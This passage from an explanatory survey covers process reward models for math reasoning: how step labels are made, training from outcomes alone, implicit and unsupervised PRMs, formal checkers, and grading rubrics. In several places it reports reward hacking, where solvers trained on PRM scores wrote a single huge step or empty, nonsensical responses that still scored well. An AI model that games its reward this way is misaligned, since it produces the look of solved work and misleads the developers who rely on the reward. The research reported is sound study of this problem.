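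Liu traces the jury's success to less correlated errors. The correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in one family and 0.47 across families. Even 0.47 is a lot. In Liu's model of the jury, if $a$ is the jurors' average accuracy, the chance that all $M$ of them are wrong is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

Four independent jurors with 80% accuracy would all be wrong 0.16% of the time. With a correlation of 0.47, the figure is 6.4%.

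The jury is completely misled only if all four jurors give the same wrong answer, which is less likely because wrong answers tend to differ. If each wrong juror has a 50% chance of giving the most tempting wrong answer, the 6.4% falls to 0.4%. Liu calls this remainder the shared-error floor and measured it at zero on AIME, 0.4% on MATH-500 and 3.0% on GPQA. It was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, higher than on GPQA, although Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it was 14.3%, partly because jurors choosing from a limited set of options are more likely to pick the same wrong answer.

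This protection mostly disappears when models grade steps, because a judge deciding whether a step is correct has only one wrong answer to give, while a juror solving a problem has many. In the example above, four judges would unanimously mislabel 6.4% of steps. The members of Liu's jury never read the steps, so the jury produces no step labels and is better evidence for using varied models to check answers than for using them to grade reasoning.

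### Judges that reason before the verdict

Longer reasoning seems to improve a language model's step grading more than majority voting does. Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9 by switching from low to high reasoning effort. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort verdicts brought no meaningful gain.

Reasoning models are not automatically good judges. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words in the instructions could shift F1 by three or four points. Some models tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. Others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens and never gave a usable verdict. This may partly explain why QwQ-32B-Preview passed so few correct solutions in the ProcessBench table.

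Khalifa and colleagues' remedy, ThinkPRM, needs little data. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K, and kept only those that were short enough, followed the format and matched the human label on every step. They fine-tuned several models on 1,000 such checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels. The conventional PRM they trained for comparison used 712,000. The 8,000 figure slightly understates the labels needed, because the rejected checks also had to be compared with human labels. They also acknowledge that a check can give the right verdicts with faulty reasoning.

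Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used no human labels in *GenPRM*. They had QwQ-32B analyze each step, write a short program to test it, run the program and read the output before judging the step. They then applied consensus filtering with a stricter rollout rule, under which a step passes only if its success rate is at least 80% of the previous step's. In solution B, the rate falls from 0.875 to 0.125 at step 2, so step 2 now fails under the rollout rule, in agreement with the judge, and the filter keeps the solution. The filter still discarded about 51% of the data, leaving 23,000 training examples.

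Fan and colleagues went further in September 2026 with TIPS, which trains its judge without step labels. The judge writes out its reasoning, labels every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards it only for that prediction. The idea is that checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, so rewarding the predictions also improves the checking.

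| Judge | Step labels used in training | Where they came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khalifa's conventional PRM | 712,000 | People |
| ThinkPRM | About 8,000 | People, matched by a model's written checks |
| GenPRM | Labels on 23,000 examples | Rollouts and a model judge that agreed |
| TIPS | None (3,200 outcome labels) | – |

With TIPS, a Qwen3 model of only 4 billion parameters improved its average F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, above the prompted GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7. Fan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the judge's written reasoning $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $\mathbf{Y}$:

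$$I(Z;\mathbf{Y}\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid \mathbf{Y},R).$$

Here $R$ is what the model has computed before it starts writing, and $D$ is the true outcome label. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is at that point, and the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate $P_e$. The third is how uncertain the outcome remains when every step label is known. Suppose the first term is 0.9 bits, the judge is wrong 5% of the time (0.29 bits) and the third term is 0.2 bits. The reasoning must then carry at least 0.41 bits about the steps. If the third term rises to 0.6 bits, this lower bound falls to 0.01 bits.

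Trace errors raise that third term. The judge earns its reward on the face-mask solution only if it predicts "correct", regardless of how it grades step 2. Steps and outcomes are also less closely linked when models act as agents, using tools over several turns. In that setting, the same 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

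## The case for dropping step annotation

TIPS trains a step judge from outcome labels alone. Some researchers go further and argue that separate step labels from people or programs are not worth collecting. They propose rewarding only final answers, deriving step scores from outcome labels or a model's own probabilities, or having software check the steps.

### Rewarding final answers alone

The Chinese lab DeepSeek made the best-known case for dropping step annotation with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with one reward for accuracy and another for following the required format, and didn't use a model to score the reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), simple rules set both rewards, for instance by matching answers or running code.

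The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. Every part of a solution gets the same credit, but the comparison still partly substitutes for step labels.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the baker's problem and two reach the right answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right solution a credit of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, though GRPO also rescales these numbers. All eight solutions begin with 4 × 6 = 24, so the credit for that step adds up to zero. Four of the wrong solutions then add the 9 sold rolls instead of subtracting them, and the credit for that step totals −1. The other two wrong solutions subtract correctly but make a mistake later, so the credit for the correct subtraction totals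 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1. Training therefore encourages the subtraction and discourages the addition, although nobody labeled either step.

This method works only if the model gets some solutions right. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight solutions fail 66% of the time, and then none of them provides a training signal.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's training started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and added a reward for language consistency. So DeepSeek dropped step labels but still used more than answer rewards to shape the form of the reasoning.

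DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, gives its reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline.

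The first two reasons are weaker for school and competition mathematics, where graders have labeled hundreds of thousands of steps. The third, reward hacking, has more support. In reward hacking, the solver learns to score well without solving the problem. *Stop Summation* (2025) trained solvers on PRM scores and found that, in one setup, the solver ended up writing a single very long step, which left the PRM nothing to compare. Adding rewards for verified answers helped, but training still collapsed at step 365 when the researchers doubled the process rewards. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the process reward kept rising while the agents' success rate peaked and then fell.

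Later open models have also relied on checkable outcomes, especially in programming, where tests take the place of a reference answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes two. DeepCoder-14B-Preview was trained on 24,000 coding problems with at least five tests each, and INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning included 8,600 programming problems with up to fifteen tests each.

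### How many right answers have wrong steps behind them

Final-answer rewards reinforce whatever reasoning reached the answer, so it matters how often that reasoning is wrong. Zheng and colleagues measured this for ProcessBench. More recently, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues checked much stronger models' solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026).

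| Problems | Models that wrote the solutions | Right-answer solutions | Share with a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 12 Qwen and Llama models | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 10 of the 12 | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8 of the 12 | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 8 of the 12 | 500 | 51.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154 | 15.6% |

ProcessBench used Llama 3 and 3.1, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues excluded the least accurate models from the two olympiad-level sets, so weaker models can't explain the higher rates there. Every model made more of these errors on harder problems, and none was much worse than the others.

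Zheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding only final answers has an underlying limitation in mathematics. The figures support that, but they don't measure the effect of R1-style training, because all these models came out before R1. The researchers also balanced the sample across models and discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators could not agree, so the figures are not the error rates of any one model in ordinary use.

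The 15.6% for the newer models may not show progress, because the two studies define errors differently. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, while Yeadon and colleagues don't count a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing. Their figure is also based on only 24 flawed solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them.

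Two other recent studies also find flaws in solutions with right answers. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models read solutions by Nemotron-3-Super to problems from AIME 2026, a US mathematics competition. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per right-answer solution, including 0.17 fatal ones, compared with 4.86 and 2.31 for wrong-answer solutions. So at most 17% of the right-answer solutions had a fatal defect, if the panel's judgments were correct. *EngTrace* (2025) used software to check the arithmetic displayed in solutions to engineering problems. It found errors in 0.6% to 14.3% of right answers, depending on the model, though models that show more arithmetic have more chances to make an error.

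### Whether outcome training improves the steps anyway

Supporters of outcome training can reply that flawed reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, so rewarding right answers should reduce it. Suppose sound solutions always reach the right answer and flawed ones reach it 10% of the time. If only 5% of a model's solutions to a hard problem are sound, about two-thirds of its right answers come from flawed solutions. Training the model to imitate only its right-answer solutions would still raise the share of sound solutions from 5% to 34%, and another round would raise it further.

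The reply fails for flaws that leave the final answer correct, such as the nonsense in the face-mask solution. Training can discourage that kind of nonsense only through other problems where it leads to wrong answers.

Outcome training may also mostly teach a model to prefer some of its existing solutions over others. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that if the right answer is already among a base model's top 15 guesses, reinforcement learning can move it to first place. If the model's most likely reasoning toward that answer contains a wrong step, training may make that step more likely too.

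Some evidence supports the reply. The imitation solver in Uesato's experiment made slightly fewer trace errors after further training on final answers, though the difference could be noise. TIPS provides stronger evidence, since rewarding its judge for predicting outcomes made it much better at finding wrong steps. But TIPS trained a model to check solutions, and a model trained to write them is under less pressure to find errors that don't affect the answer.

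A direct test would grade the same solver's reasoning before and after outcome training, but language models are poor graders of it. The metric CoT-Pass@k counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge model accepts its reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into 720 solutions and found that errors that left the final answer correct hardly changed how often the judges accepted the reasoning. The metric's specified judge accepted 71% of solutions whose final answer the researchers had corrupted.

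Yeadon and colleagues found a related weakness in eight models. Telling the models the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions with wrong answers that they caught by 30 percentage points, but did not measurably help them catch flawed solutions with right answers. Telling seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct lowered the share they flagged by 66 percentage points. If a judge knows the answer, outcome training could therefore appear to improve reasoning when it has only improved the answers.

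### Deriving step scores from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues proposed a way to get step scores from outcome labels in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). They train an outcome reward model, but define its score for a solution $y$ as a comparison between two language models. One is the model in training, $\pi$, and the other is a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this training:

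$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Training raises the score of right-answer solutions and lowers that of wrong-answer ones. Because the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the score splits into one term per step:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_t \mid s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid s_{<t})}$$

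Each term is an implicit process reward. Suppose the reference model gives "24 + 9 = 33" a probability of 0.30 after the first step, and the trained model gives it 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the step's reward is log(0.05/0.30), or about −1.8. If the correct subtraction has a probability of 0.40 under the reference model and 0.60 under the trained model, its reward is about +0.4.

Outcome labels constrain only the total, so one might wonder whether the split means anything. Let $y_{\le t}$ be the solution up to step $t$. If the reference model finishes the solution from there, the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all the ways it could do so is exactly $\pi(y_{\le t})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})$, because the reference probabilities of the continuations cancel. The running total of step rewards is therefore

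$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The running total summarizes how well the solution is likely to end, as a rollout label does, but without anyone having to run rollouts. Each step's reward is the change in that summary. Zhang's objection to rollouts still applies, because predicting success is different from judging whether a step is correct. The equation also holds for any two models, so the step rewards are only as good as the outcome scores they are based on.

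PRIME (2025) uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. As the solver generates new solutions, PRIME checks their final answers and uses the results to update both the solver and the implicit PRM. This partly answers DeepSeek's complaint about retraining, because keeping the PRM current with the solver requires no new step labels.

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, turn an ordinary outcome model into a source of step labels. They train a verifier to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. If $f_t$ is its confidence after step $t$, the relative change caused by the next step is

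$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_{t+1}-f_t}{f_t}.$$

The method labels a step incorrect if confidence falls by at least 50% at that step, and it labels every later step incorrect too. If confidence in solution B falls from 0.90 to 0.30 at the wrong addition, the method catches the error because the drop is 67%. It would miss a gradual decline from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.18, because each step lowers confidence by less than half.

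The 50% threshold had a precision of 85% and a recall of 90% on calculation errors, where the two sides of an equals sign don't match. This is a narrow test, since a calculator can find the same errors. But labeling a MATH solution took only 273 tokens on average, compared with 21,626 for rollouts.

The labels seem to add little. When Lu and colleagues trained a new verifier only on AutoPSV labels, it did slightly worse than the outcome verifier that had produced them. Given five Mixtral solutions per problem, it chose a correct one on 71.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 74.1% for the outcome verifier. Further training the original verifier on the labels helped a little, raising its accuracy in another run from 74.9% to 76.0%. Adding labels for 7,000 problems without reference answers raised it to 78.2%. So the main benefit may be that a trained verifier can label problems without reference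 answers.

### Training a PRM without any labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, drops outcome labels as well. The method inserts a plus sign after each step up to a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself. It then reads how probable a language model finds those signs. For a supposed error at step $j$, the score is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

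If the model gives a probability of 0.95 to a plus after step 1 of solution B and 0.70 to a minus after step 2, the score for an error at step 2 is −0.41. The score for no error is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of three plus signs, which is −1.77 for probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60. The method therefore ranks an error at step 2 above no error.

The researchers score about 13 solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. This biased the model toward giving every solution the same verdict, so they added a penalty for that. They then trained a PRM to find the error positions with the highest joint score. The training solutions came from PRM800K, with the human labels removed.

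The PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench was about 48, compared with 37 for scoring each solution separately with the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. That baseline is weak because it takes a plus or minus from the model without any reasoning. When Zheng and colleagues had the same model write critiques and took a majority vote over eight of them, it reached 52.2. The unsupervised PRM takes much less compute to run, but it scored lower than prompting its base model this way.

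Its best results are in reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests after training with different rewards.

| Solver | Final answers only | PRM trained on human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed | 48.6* |

*Measured at the last saved point before reward hacking.

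Results with the PRM trained on human labels support DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on that PRM's scores collapsed within 50 iterations, and Qwen2.5-7B learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that scored well. But both Qwen2.5-Math solvers completed training on the unsupervised PRM's scores without signs of hacking, so DeepSeek's "inevitably" is too strong. They also ended up more accurate than solvers trained on final answers alone, which counts against dropping step scores altogether.

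The same paper compared PRMs at choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Accuracy was 60.1% with the unsupervised PRM, 60.0% and 60.1% with two implicit PRMs, and between 60.0% and 60.8% with seven PRMs trained on step labels. These similar scores don't show that step labels are unnecessary, because the test evidently doesn't distinguish PRMs that find errors well from those that don't. The Math-Shepherd PRM and one trained on PRM800K both scored 60.4%, although their F1 scores on ProcessBench are 31.5 and 56.5.

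### Having software check the steps

A formal checker can determine whether a step follows from its premises, without a grader or a reference answer. The FoVer method uses two such tools (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*). Z3 tests whether logical formulas can all be true together, and Isabelle checks mathematical proofs.

Suppose we know that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. A model has to decide whether C follows, and writes two steps:

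1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

For each step, Z3 searches for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds none for step 1, so that step is valid. It does find one for step 2, where B is true and C is false, so that step is invalid. The model should have used the rule that B implies C. The conclusion is still correct, so an outcome label would mark this solution correct, and rollouts probably would too.

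Kamoi and colleagues labeled 40,000 steps in this way, half from logic problems and half from formal proofs about grade-school word problems. They then trained PRMs on the labels and used ProcessBench to test how well the PRMs ranked correct steps above incorrect ones in ordinary written mathematics. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Training raised the score from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen2.5 7B.

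Z3 and Isabelle can check only steps written in a formal language, so the PRM has to generalize from those steps to ones written in English. It doesn't always do this well. One of the PRMs lowered its score for a step from 1.00 to 0.68 because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which most graders would accept.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, create the errors themselves. They start from a correct chain of logical steps, corrupt one step, and recompute the later steps as if the corrupted one were true. Changing the subtraction in solution A to an addition and recomputing the rest would produce solution B. A prover then confirms that the corrupted step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, or that it breaks the rules of the chain in some other way. They therefore know from the start where the first error is. Finally, they translate both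 chains into English.

The prover's guarantee covers the logical chain but not its later translation. The errors also come from fixed templates, so they may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. This may be why the method transfers poorly to mathematics. Training on 20,000 examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1 to only 19.2. When choosing among eight solutions on logic benchmarks, the trained PRM picked a correct one 59.1% of the time, up from 52.8%.

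Bhat, of CoreThink AI, moves the reasoning out of the model and into a program. Each part of the program has a contract, a set of conditions that its output must meet. One part puts tasks in order. Software can check exhaustively that the order contains every task once and respects the listed dependencies, but a language model lists those dependencies. If the model omits one, the order can satisfy the contract and still be wrong. Bhat therefore distinguishes contracts that guarantee a property from those that only catch some violations.

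Bhat argues that contracts leave less room for reward hacking than a PRM does, because a contract checks whether a step is good and a PRM only predicts it. On a coding benchmark and a tool-use benchmark, the method scored an average of 27.8 points higher than models trained by reinforcement learning. Those were published models of different sizes with different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts. Bhat excludes tasks whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as summarization. The contracts apply to the outputs of parts of a program, so they can't label the lines of an ordinary written solution.

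Even in calculation-heavy subjects, software misses some errors that a reader would catch. *EngTrace* notes that a response can misstate the engineering rule it applies, compute the right answer anyway and pass every automatic check.

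## Where a step ends and what makes it correct

Anyone collecting step labels has to decide where steps end and what "correct" means. Two graders can disagree because they divided the solution differently. A human grader's label for a line can also differ from one based on rollouts, without either being wrong, because the two methods measure different things.

### Splitting a solution into steps

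Suppose solution B to the baker's problem combined its first two lines into one step: "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 9 = 33, so 33 rolls remain." A grader would have to mark the whole step wrong, including the correct multiplication. A step can also be too short to grade, because a fragment such as "24 +" contains no claim to check.

One solution is to train the model to write each step on its own line. Lightman and colleagues prompted their base model with a few examples, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions for one pass. They wanted to teach it the format, not to improve its mathematics. This works only for a model that the researchers can train. Zhang and colleagues instead took solutions from existing models and split them at blank lines.

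Blank lines do not reliably separate steps when the solutions come from many models. Zheng and colleagues found that some ProcessBench solutions had so many blank lines that the steps were short and logically incomplete, while others had long paragraphs that combined several pieces of reasoning. Annotators could not easily apply one standard to both. The researchers therefore replaced every line break with a space and prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the text. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers removed any solution whose final answer changed. Any remaining changes should matter little, because the experts graded the reformatted text.

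Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, object that line breaks rarely mark the points where a solution could go either way. A model is usually very confident when it starts a new line. They instead end a step wherever the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote, with the threshold set so that 2% of tokens qualify. A 300-token solution would have about six such points. They often fall inside a calculation or just before the final answer. In solution B, one might fall at the plus sign, where the model chose to add the sold rolls. (The 2% comes from a claim about how much of human thinking is deliberate, which is an odd basis for a setting in a language model.)

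Liu and colleagues labeled these steps with rollouts, trained a PRM on them, and let the PRM choose the next token whenever the solver was unsure. One solver's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.5% on GSM8K and from 25.0% to 28.6% on MATH-500. The same solver reached 75.7% and 27.6% when the Math-Shepherd PRM chose the tokens instead. The PRMs also differed in their base models and training data, so the way the steps were split may not explain the gap. This way of splitting suits rollouts better than human graders, because a person can't judge half an equation but a rollout can start from one.

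Solutions from reasoning models need coarser steps because they can run to thousands of tokens. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions average 4,418 tokens, and splitting them at blank lines gave too many steps, many of them trivial, so GPT-4 was used to group the steps into sections that each cover one subtask. The average solution has 16 sections, and the longest has 53.

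*Beyond the First Error* instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model to divide its own reasoning into steps by meaning, using about 2,000 re-split solutions. On AIME 2024 problems, the model's solutions averaged 26 steps of about 500 tokens each, so a label on one step locates an error only to within several hundred words.

The splitting rule may matter less when a PRM only has to choose among whole solutions. *Beyond the First Error* also tested its PRM on another model's solutions to the 30 AIME problems, splitting them either at blank lines or at words that signal second thoughts, such as "reconsider". The PRM chose a correct solution to 15 problems with the first rule and 16 with the second. For three other PRMs, the rule changed the result by at most one problem.

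A third approach to long solutions classifies each sentence by its purpose. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) takes its categories from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud while working on unfamiliar mathematics problems. He distinguished six kinds of episode: reading, analyzing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) uses eight categories and a set of 7,067 sentences with human-verified tags. GPT-5 agreed best with the human tags, so the researchers used it to tag the rest of their data. A smaller trained classifier can also tag sentences fairly well. One in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.754 against reference tags on 18,000 new sentences, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is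 perfect.

These tags could help a grader decide what standard to apply to a sentence, though they don't record whether it is correct. For example, "Perhaps n = 3 works" is reasonable while exploring, even if n = 3 turns out not to work, but stating the same guess as a conclusion would be an error.

### What graders count as a mistake

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find a "major mistake", which could be either incorrect information or a step that the solver would have to undo. The second kind includes steps that contain nothing false but lead to a dead end.

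The PRM800K graders had four choices: Great, Okay, Bad and Unsure. The first three correspond to the positive, neutral and negative ratings in the data. According to the instructions that OpenAI released with the dataset, a Great step had to meet four conditions:

- **Correct:** nothing in the step is wrong.
- **Verifiable:** a grader can check it in about 30 seconds, or a little longer if rusty on the topic. Using a calculator or quickly looking up a theorem is fine, but a step that needs pencil and paper is Bad.
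- **Appropriate:** it fits the steps before it. It may also point out an earlier mistake that nobody had noticed.
- **Insightful:** a smart person might reasonably try it.

An Okay step is correct and reasonable but adds nothing of substance. In the instructions' example, the problem is to find the last digit of 2^10000. Listing powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32) is Great at first because it helps reveal the repeating pattern in the last digits. If the solution keeps listing powers without identifying the pattern, it is no longer making progress, and the grader should switch to Okay somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10.

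PRM800K's negative label, Bad, covers false statements, but also gibberish, irrelevant remarks, unreasonable suggestions and reasoning that goes in circles. Even a true statement can be Bad if it is poorly explained. An approach that eventually fails can be Great if it wasn't obviously hopeless, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts.

OpenAI told graders to use Unsure sparingly, for cases the instructions didn't cover. It also told them they didn't have to be completely systematic about borderline cases, which helps explain the uneven use of neutral ratings in the released records.

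Lightman and colleagues' paper also describes "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, the label indicates ambiguity and can cover a subtly misleading step. In an appendix, a neutral step must be correct and easy to verify but make no progress, which is closer to the instructions. A subtly misleading step would be neutral under the first description but probably negative under the second. Whether neutral steps counted as correct or incorrect had little effect on how well the PRM chose solutions. When solutions were scored by the product of their step scores, counting neutral steps as incorrect lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by only 0.8 percentage points.

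The instructions also show how to grade a solution that leaves something out. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0, and the solution runs:

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

Step 1 is Great. Step 2 divides both sides by x on the condition that x is not 0. Nothing in it is false, so it can be Great too, or Okay because it leaves some confusion about what happens if x is 0. Step 3 is Bad because it gives the answer without considering x = 0, which is the other solution. The solver could have returned to that case at any point before the answer, so OpenAI had graders check for completeness there. If step 2 had divided by x without the condition, the error would have been in step 2.

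The same rule applies to proofs. In a second version of the example, the task is apparently to prove that every solution is an integer. If a solver shows that −1 is an integer and then declares the proof finished, the last step gets a Bad label. Every solution is an integer, but the proof is incomplete because the solver still had to add only that 0 is an integer too.

Zheng and colleagues gave the ProcessBench annotators four kinds of error to look for. The examples in this table are invented or come from the problems above.

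| Kind of error | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical | Wrong calculations, algebra or use of formulas | 4 × 6 = 26 |
| Logical | Invalid deductions or unwarranted assumptions | The formula works for n = 1, 2 and 3, so it always works |
| Conceptual | Misunderstanding a concept or the problem | Adding the rolls that the baker sold |
| Completeness | Missing conditions or justifications that affect validity | Forgetting x = 0 |

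The list was not exhaustive, and annotators could also rely on their own expertise. They didn't have to record which kind of error they found. None of the four kinds concerns usefulness, so a true but repetitive step would normally pass in ProcessBench, while a PRM800K grader might rate it Bad for making no progress. When researchers train a PRM on PRM800K and test it on ProcessBench, some of the PRM's apparent mistakes may come from this difference.

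### True, helpful or still able to succeed

Researchers disagree about what a step label should measure. Zhang and colleagues treat a step as either correct or incorrect, whatever happens later. Li and colleagues define a step's quality as the chance of reaching the right answer from that prefix. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a process reward should measure how much a step changes that chance, because process rewards exist to help a model find right answers, and the model may need to write trivial or repetitive steps to reach them. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* treats finding errors and estimating value as separate tasks, and its PRM finds errors before it estimates value.

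For example, suppose a solver working on x² + x = 0 goes on to find both solutions 95% of the time after step 1 but only 50% of the time after step 2, because it often fails to return to the case x = 0.

| What the label measures | Label for step 2 |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the step is true | Correct |
| Whether it makes progress | −0.45, a setback |
| Whether the answer is still reachable | Yes, with a 50% chance of success |

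All three labels are reasonable. A teacher checking the argument would want the first, a developer trying to keep the solver from risky moves would prefer the second, and a program deciding whether to continue a partial solution would need the third.

How to combine the scores also depends on what they mean. Multiplying works when each score covers only its own step. But Uesato's labels cover all the steps so far, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also labels prefixes. If three steps each have a 90% chance of being correct, ideal scores for the prefixes would be 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. The last score already covers the whole solution, while multiplying all three would give 0.53.

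An example shows why Zhang and colleagues use only the last score when the scores are chances of success. Suppose two solutions to a hard problem have these scores:

| Solution | Scores after each step | Product | Minimum | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.027 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first solution starts with an unpromising idea that works, and the second gradually goes wrong. The product and the minimum of the step scores both rank the second solution higher, because the first looked unlikely to succeed early on. The last step's score correctly ranks the first higher.

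Progress scores should be added. If $q_t$ is the chance of success after step $t$, and $q_0$ is the chance before the first step, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (q_t - q_{t-1}) = q_T - q_0.$$

All solutions to the same problem start from the same $q_0$, so ranking them by total progress gives the same order as ranking by their chance of success after the last step.

### When a solution corrects its own mistake

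Suppose the model writing solution B corrects its mistake after wrongly getting 33 rolls in step 2 and 11 bags in step 3. In step 4 it goes back to the 24 rolls and subtracts 9 to get 15, and in step 5 it divides by 3 to get the right answer, 5 bags.

The labels depend heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark everything from the first error on as wrong | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
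| Stop at the first error | Correct | Incorrect | No label | No label | No label |
| Give credit for the correction | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Use hard rollout labels from a solver that rechecks its work | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Uesato and colleagues used the first rule, and Lightman and colleagues used the second. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* argues for the first because the correctness of a single step is poorly defined after an error, but once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. The first rule is consistent, but it labels step 4 "incorrect" only because of the earlier mistake, so the label gives no information about the correction.

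*Beyond the First Error* uses the third rule and also gives credit to a step that starts a sound new approach. Pandit and colleagues similarly told their graders not to apply "error carried forward", the practice among some exam markers of giving credit for sound work based on an earlier wrong result. Step 3 would therefore be incorrect. Steps 4 and 5 should pass because they go back to the correct result of step 1.

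If the solver usually corrects the mistake, rollouts can't distinguish these cases unless a language model screens out self-corrections, as in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. The choice of solver also matters more for longer solutions. When *Beyond the First Error* labeled 1,000 solutions with two solvers, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer.

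The same paper tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no wrong steps, and the other had wrong steps that were later corrected. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each PRM judged correct.

| PRM | No wrong steps | Corrected errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79 | 27 |

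Part of the drop in the paper's figures reflects a different definition of "correct". The paper treats the lower figures as a loss of accuracy, which assumes that an error shouldn't count against a solution that later corrects it. Under first-error labeling, a PRM is right to reject such a solution.

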